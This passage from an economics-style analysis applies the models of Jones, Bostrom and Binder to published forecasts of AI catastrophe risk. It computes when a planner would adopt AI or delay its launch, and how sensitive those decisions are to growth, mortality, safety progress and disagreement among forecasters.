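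|---|---|---|---|
| 74 years | 0.14% | 23 | 71% |
| 10 years | 1.05% | 4 | 15% |
| 18 months | 7.0% | 0 | 2.5% |

A planner who expects the danger to be spread over the rest of the century would use the AI even at a p(doom) of 70 percent, while one who expects all of it within 18 months would not use it at 3 percent. At 10 percent, a planner would not use the AI if the danger falls within about six years.

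Samotsvety's estimate of a 25 percent risk by 2100 equals 0.39 percent a year, well below the stopping point. The annual rate would be 4 percent, well above that point, if the risk over the same period were 95 percent. Gan converts the AI Futures Project's 75 percent into a cumulative hazard of 1.386, or 92 percent a year over 18 months.

Most forecasters probably don't think the risk is spread evenly over 74 years. There is little danger of a takeover before AI is capable of one, and the danger may be concentrated in a few years after that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AI that beats nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work around 2050, assuming it comes this century. If all the danger came after 2050, a 10 percent risk by 2100 would be 0.21 percent a year instead of 0.14.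 Concentrating the same risk in a short takeoff would raise the annual figure far more.

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the 2026 panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. These figures imply a hazard of roughly 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.1 percent a year afterwards. Both rates are far below Jones's stopping point, and most of these catastrophes would presumably leave survivors.

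### The same risks in four calculations

The next table treats each published figure as the chance that launching AI today would cause extinction. The two columns for Jones's second model assume γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, first with mortality unchanged and then with it halved. The column for Bostrom (2026) uses his simplest timing model, which counts only people now alive. Binder's model counts all future generations and includes a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Both timing models assume safety progress of 10 percent a year. The results are new calculations from the formulas published by Jones, Bostrom and Binder.

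| Launch risk today | Jones, mortality unchanged (cutoff 4.9%) | Jones, mortality halved (cutoff 29%) | Bostrom's wait | Binder's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Adopt | Adopt | None | None |
| 3% | Adopt | Adopt | None | 11 years |
| 5% | Refuse | Adopt | None | 16 years |
| 10% | Refuse | Adopt | None | 22 years |
| 25% | Refuse | Adopt | 2.8 years | 31 years |
| 75% | Refuse | Refuse | 13 years | 42 years |
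| 95% | Refuse | Refuse | 15 years | 44 years |

Launching now is optimal in all four models if the probability of catastrophe is 0.4 percent, close to the tournament superforecasters' figure, and in none of them if it is 75 percent or more. Between those figures, the best choice depends on the model. At 10 percent, it is to refuse AI in one model, adopt it permanently in another, launch it at once in a third and wait 22 years in the fourth.

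"Refuse" in the table means refusing AI at its present level of risk. Jones's model has no option to wait, but research could bring the risk below the cutoff. At 10 percent safety progress a year, a risk of 95 percent would fall to 29 percent after 11 years and to 4.9 percent after 28.

### Is the probability the most important input?

The table below shows how far the answer moves in each of the last three models when one of the assumptions above is changed at a time. For the two timing models, today's launch risk is 25 percent except where a row lists a different value.

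| Result before the change | Assumption | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's cutoff: 4.9% | Curvature, γ | 1.01 to 3 | 35% to 1.9% |
| | Fall in mortality | None to half | 4.9% to 29% |
| | Growth with AI | 4.5% a year to infinite consumption | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| | Value of a year of life | 9 to 4.5 years of consumption | 3.4% to 6.3% |
| Bostrom's wait: 2.8 years | Launch risk today | 0.4% to 95% | None to 15 years |
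| | Yearly death rate before launch | 2.5% to 0.8% | 2.8 to 13 years |
| | Years of life gained | 1,360 to 20 | 2.8 to 13 years |
| | Safety progress per year | 1% to 50% | None to 2.9 years |
| Binder's wait: 31 years | Launch risk today | 0.4% to 95% | None to 44 years |
| | Safety progress per year | 1% to 50% | 101 to 7 years |
| | Background hazard per year | 0.0001% to 1% | 97 to 10 years |

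In Jones's second model, the cutoff depends most on the curvature of utility and on longer lives. Growth and the value of a year of life move it by only a few percentage points, which would change the decision for someone who put the risk at 5 percent but not for someone who put it at 10 percent.

The catastrophe probability changes the wait in Bostrom's model more than anything else in the table. But replacing his death rate with the actual one, about 0.8 percent a year, lengthens the wait by ten years, nearly as much as raising the launch risk from 25 to 95 percent. Reducing the life gained from 1,360 years to 20 lengthens it by about as much.

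In Binder's model, varying either the speed of safety research or the danger from other causes changes the wait by about 90 years, twice as much as the entire published range of probabilities does. This comparison slightly understates the relative importance of the probability, because a background hazard of 1 percent is very pessimistic. Safety progress is the more serious uncertainty, since nobody has measured it and rates of 1 and 50 percent are both conceivable.

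The choice of whose interests to count affects the wait more than most of these assumptions do. At a launch risk of 25 percent, moving from Bostrom's model to Binder's lengthens the wait from 2.8 to 31 years. Within Bostrom's model, even raising the launch risk to 100 percent would not lengthen the wait that much.

With 10 percent growth, the cutoff probability in Jones's second model ranges from 1.9 percent, for γ = 3 and no health gains, to 57 percent, for γ = 1.01 and halved mortality. The planner adopts AI under every combination of these assumptions if the probability of catastrophe is below that range, and under none of them if it is above. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or the AI Futures Project's 75 percent therefore reaches the same decision whichever combination holds. The tournament experts' 3 percent, the AI researchers' 5 percent and Samotsvety's 25 percent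 all fall inside the range, so anyone who accepts one of those figures would usually learn more about the decision from better evidence on health gains or the curvature γ than from a slightly better estimate of the risk.

In Jones's first model, the period over which the risk is spread can matter as much as the probability of catastrophe. Raising the probability from 3 to 25 percent multiplies the yearly hazard by about nine, while concentrating a given total risk in 18 months instead of 74 years multiplies it by 49.

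### How sharply the advice changes

In Jones's second model, when AI brings no health gains, raising the risk from 3 to 5 percent changes the planner's decision from accepting AI to refusing it. Raising the risk further, even to 95 percent, doesn't change the decision again. His first model has a similar threshold at a hazard of 1.67 percent a year, but below that threshold the hazard also affects how long the AI runs.

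In the timing models, the wait depends on the logarithm of the risk once the risk is above the launch threshold. At 10 percent safety progress, tripling the risk adds 10.4 years. Going from 3 to 9 percent therefore changes Binder's wait as much as going from 25 to 75 percent, a change eight times as large in percentage points. A disagreement over whether the risk is 1 or 5 percent changes this planner's wait by 15 years, while a disagreement over 75 or 95 percent hardly affects it.

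The optimal decision switches abruptly from adopting AI to rejecting it as the risk rises, but the expected welfare from adoption changes gradually. With γ = 2 and no health gains, adopting AI at a 3 percent risk raises expected welfare by 2 percent. Adopting it at a 5 percent risk lowers expected welfare by about 0.1 percent, and at a 95 percent risk by 95 percent. A planner who mistakes a 5 percent risk for a 3 percent one would therefore wrongly adopt AI, but lose almost no expected welfare.

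Misjudging the risk can also do little harm in Binder's model, as long as the planner waits a reasonable time. Suppose the true launch risk is 25 percent. A planner who believes it is 10 percent waits 22 years instead of 31, and humanity's chance of success falls only from 96.0 to 95.5 percent. If the planner believes it is 3 percent, the chance of success falls to 91 percent. If the planner believes it is 0.4 percent and launches immediately, the chance falls to 75 percent.

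Overestimating the risk does less harm in this model than underestimating it. If the true risk is 3 percent and the planner acts as if it were 25 percent, the extra 20 years of waiting lower the chance of success from 98 to 97 percent. The mistake would be much worse for people now alive, because more than a billion of them would die during those 20 years. So in Binder's model, a planner who is unsure of the risk has a reason to lean towards the higher estimates, but that reason is much weaker for a planner who counts only existing people.

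### Forecasts that disagree

A planner who takes several forecasts of a one-time risk seriously should average them, weighting each by how much the planner trusts it. An even chance that the risk is 3 or 95 percent is equivalent to a risk of 49 percent, because expected welfare depends only on the overall chance of survival. Averaging also works in Bostrom's and Binder's simplest models if the rate of safety progress is known.

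Published summaries often report the median, but a planner who gives every respondent equal weight should use the mean. The AI researchers' median was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Using the mean instead of the median lengthens Binder's wait from 16 to 27 years. In Jones's second model with γ = 2, the planner accepts a probability of catastrophe of up to 9.7 percent for an AI that brings 10 percent growth and reduces mortality by a tenth, and would therefore adopt it at the median and refuse it at the mean. Bostrom's simplest model favors an immediate launch at either probability.

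Samotsvety removed the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds. This usually gives less weight to a few very high estimates than an ordinary average does. For forecasts of 3 and 91.5 percent, it gives 37 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 47 percent. This may well be a good way to forecast, but a planner who treats each member's view as a real possibility would need the individual forecasts.

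Yearly hazards need a different calculation because survival compounds. Suppose a planner thinks the probability of extinction by 2100 is equally likely to be 3 or 95 percent. Over 74 years, those probabilities correspond to hazards of 0.04 and 4.05 percent a year, which average 2.04 percent. A planner who knew the hazard was 2.04 percent would leave the AI off, because that exceeds the 1.67 percent stopping point.

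The average chance of surviving all 74 years, however, is 51 percent if the hazard is uncertain, compared with 22 percent if it is known to be 2.04 percent. Most of the difference comes from the possibility that the AI is fairly safe. Under logarithmic utility, running the AI for 74 years would raise expected utility from 6 to 6.8 if the hazard is uncertain, so the planner should run it, but would lower expected utility to 3 if the hazard is known. Using the average hazard exaggerates the danger of long use because, in the more dangerous case, humanity probably dies early, so the high hazard in later years adds little to the total risk.

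This makes a planner with logarithmic utility more willing to gamble when the experts disagree, which many people would find hard to accept. The effect is much smaller when utility is close to its upper bound. With γ = 2, the planner leaves the AI off whether the hazard is known or uncertain, because even the safer case adds too little utility.

### If large gains and large dangers go together

The calculations so far vary the probability of catastrophe but hold AI's benefits fixed. Jones suspects that large benefits and large dangers go together, and the 2026 panel's forecasts fit this view. Its median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if it soon matches or surpasses the best people across cognitive and physical work.

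In a simple version of Jones's second model, the planner accepts less overall risk when AI's danger is correlated with its power. Suppose AI has an even chance of being powerful, in which case it brings 10 percent growth and halves mortality. Otherwise it changes nothing. The planner must decide before finding out, and γ is 2. If the danger is the same in both cases, the planner accepts a risk of up to 17 percent. If only powerful AI is dangerous, the planner accepts a risk of up to 29 percent in that case, or 14.5 percent overall. The planner is more cautious because catastrophe then occurs only in the cases where survival would have been worth most.

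The effect is modest, and it almost disappears without health gains. The highest acceptable overall risk is then 2.5 percent if danger and power are unrelated and 2.4 percent if they go together, because at γ = 2 the economic growth from a powerful AI adds very little to welfare.

A more serious error is to compare an overall p(doom) with a cutoff that assumes the benefits are certain. Someone might put the overall risk at 20 percent, see that it is below Jones's 29 percent cutoff, and conclude that AI is worth adopting. But if there is a 50 percent chance that AI will be powerful, and only powerful AI is dangerous, the risk from powerful AI is 40 percent, which is above the cutoff, so the planner should refuse it.

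The chain of events in Growiec and Prettner includes this connection, since extinction and explosive growth both require an AI takeover. Different probabilities for the steps in the chain can produce a similar p(doom). If all four steps have a 50 percent chance, p(doom) is 19 percent. If AI is certain to arrive and has an 80 percent chance of taking over, but misalignment and later failure have only a 10 percent chance each, p(doom) is 15 percent.

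In the first case, a takeover leads to catastrophe 75 percent of the time, and the overall chance of a takeover that goes well is only 6 percent. In the second, catastrophe follows 19 percent of takeovers, and the chance of one that goes well is 65 percent. A planner who used the 29 percent cutoff and could still prevent the takeover would do so in the first case but not in the second. Growiec and Prettner offer these step probabilities as illustrations, and nobody appears to have asked forecasters for their own.

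The estimates of growth and risk should also come from the same scenario. The economists in the Institute's earlier survey expected growth of 3.5 percent in 2050 with rapid AI progress. With γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 2.1 percent if mortality stays the same and 27 percent if it halves. The panel's 10 percent risk for rapid progress lies between the two, so the decision again depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If slow progress raised growth from 2 to 2.5 percent and did nothing for health, the cutoff would be 0.8 percent, below the panel's 2 percent risk. The planner could therefore reject the safer AI and accept the more dangerous one if it halved mortality. Both comparisons overstate the danger because they treat every catastrophe in the panel's forecasts as extinction.

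A system that is hard to control is probably also hard to make safe, so high risk may go along with slow safety progress. If a launch today carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe and safety improves by 1 percent a year instead of 10, the optimal wait in Bostrom's model falls from 13 to 8 years, because people now alive would gain little by waiting longer. In Binder's model, it rises from 42 to 210 years.
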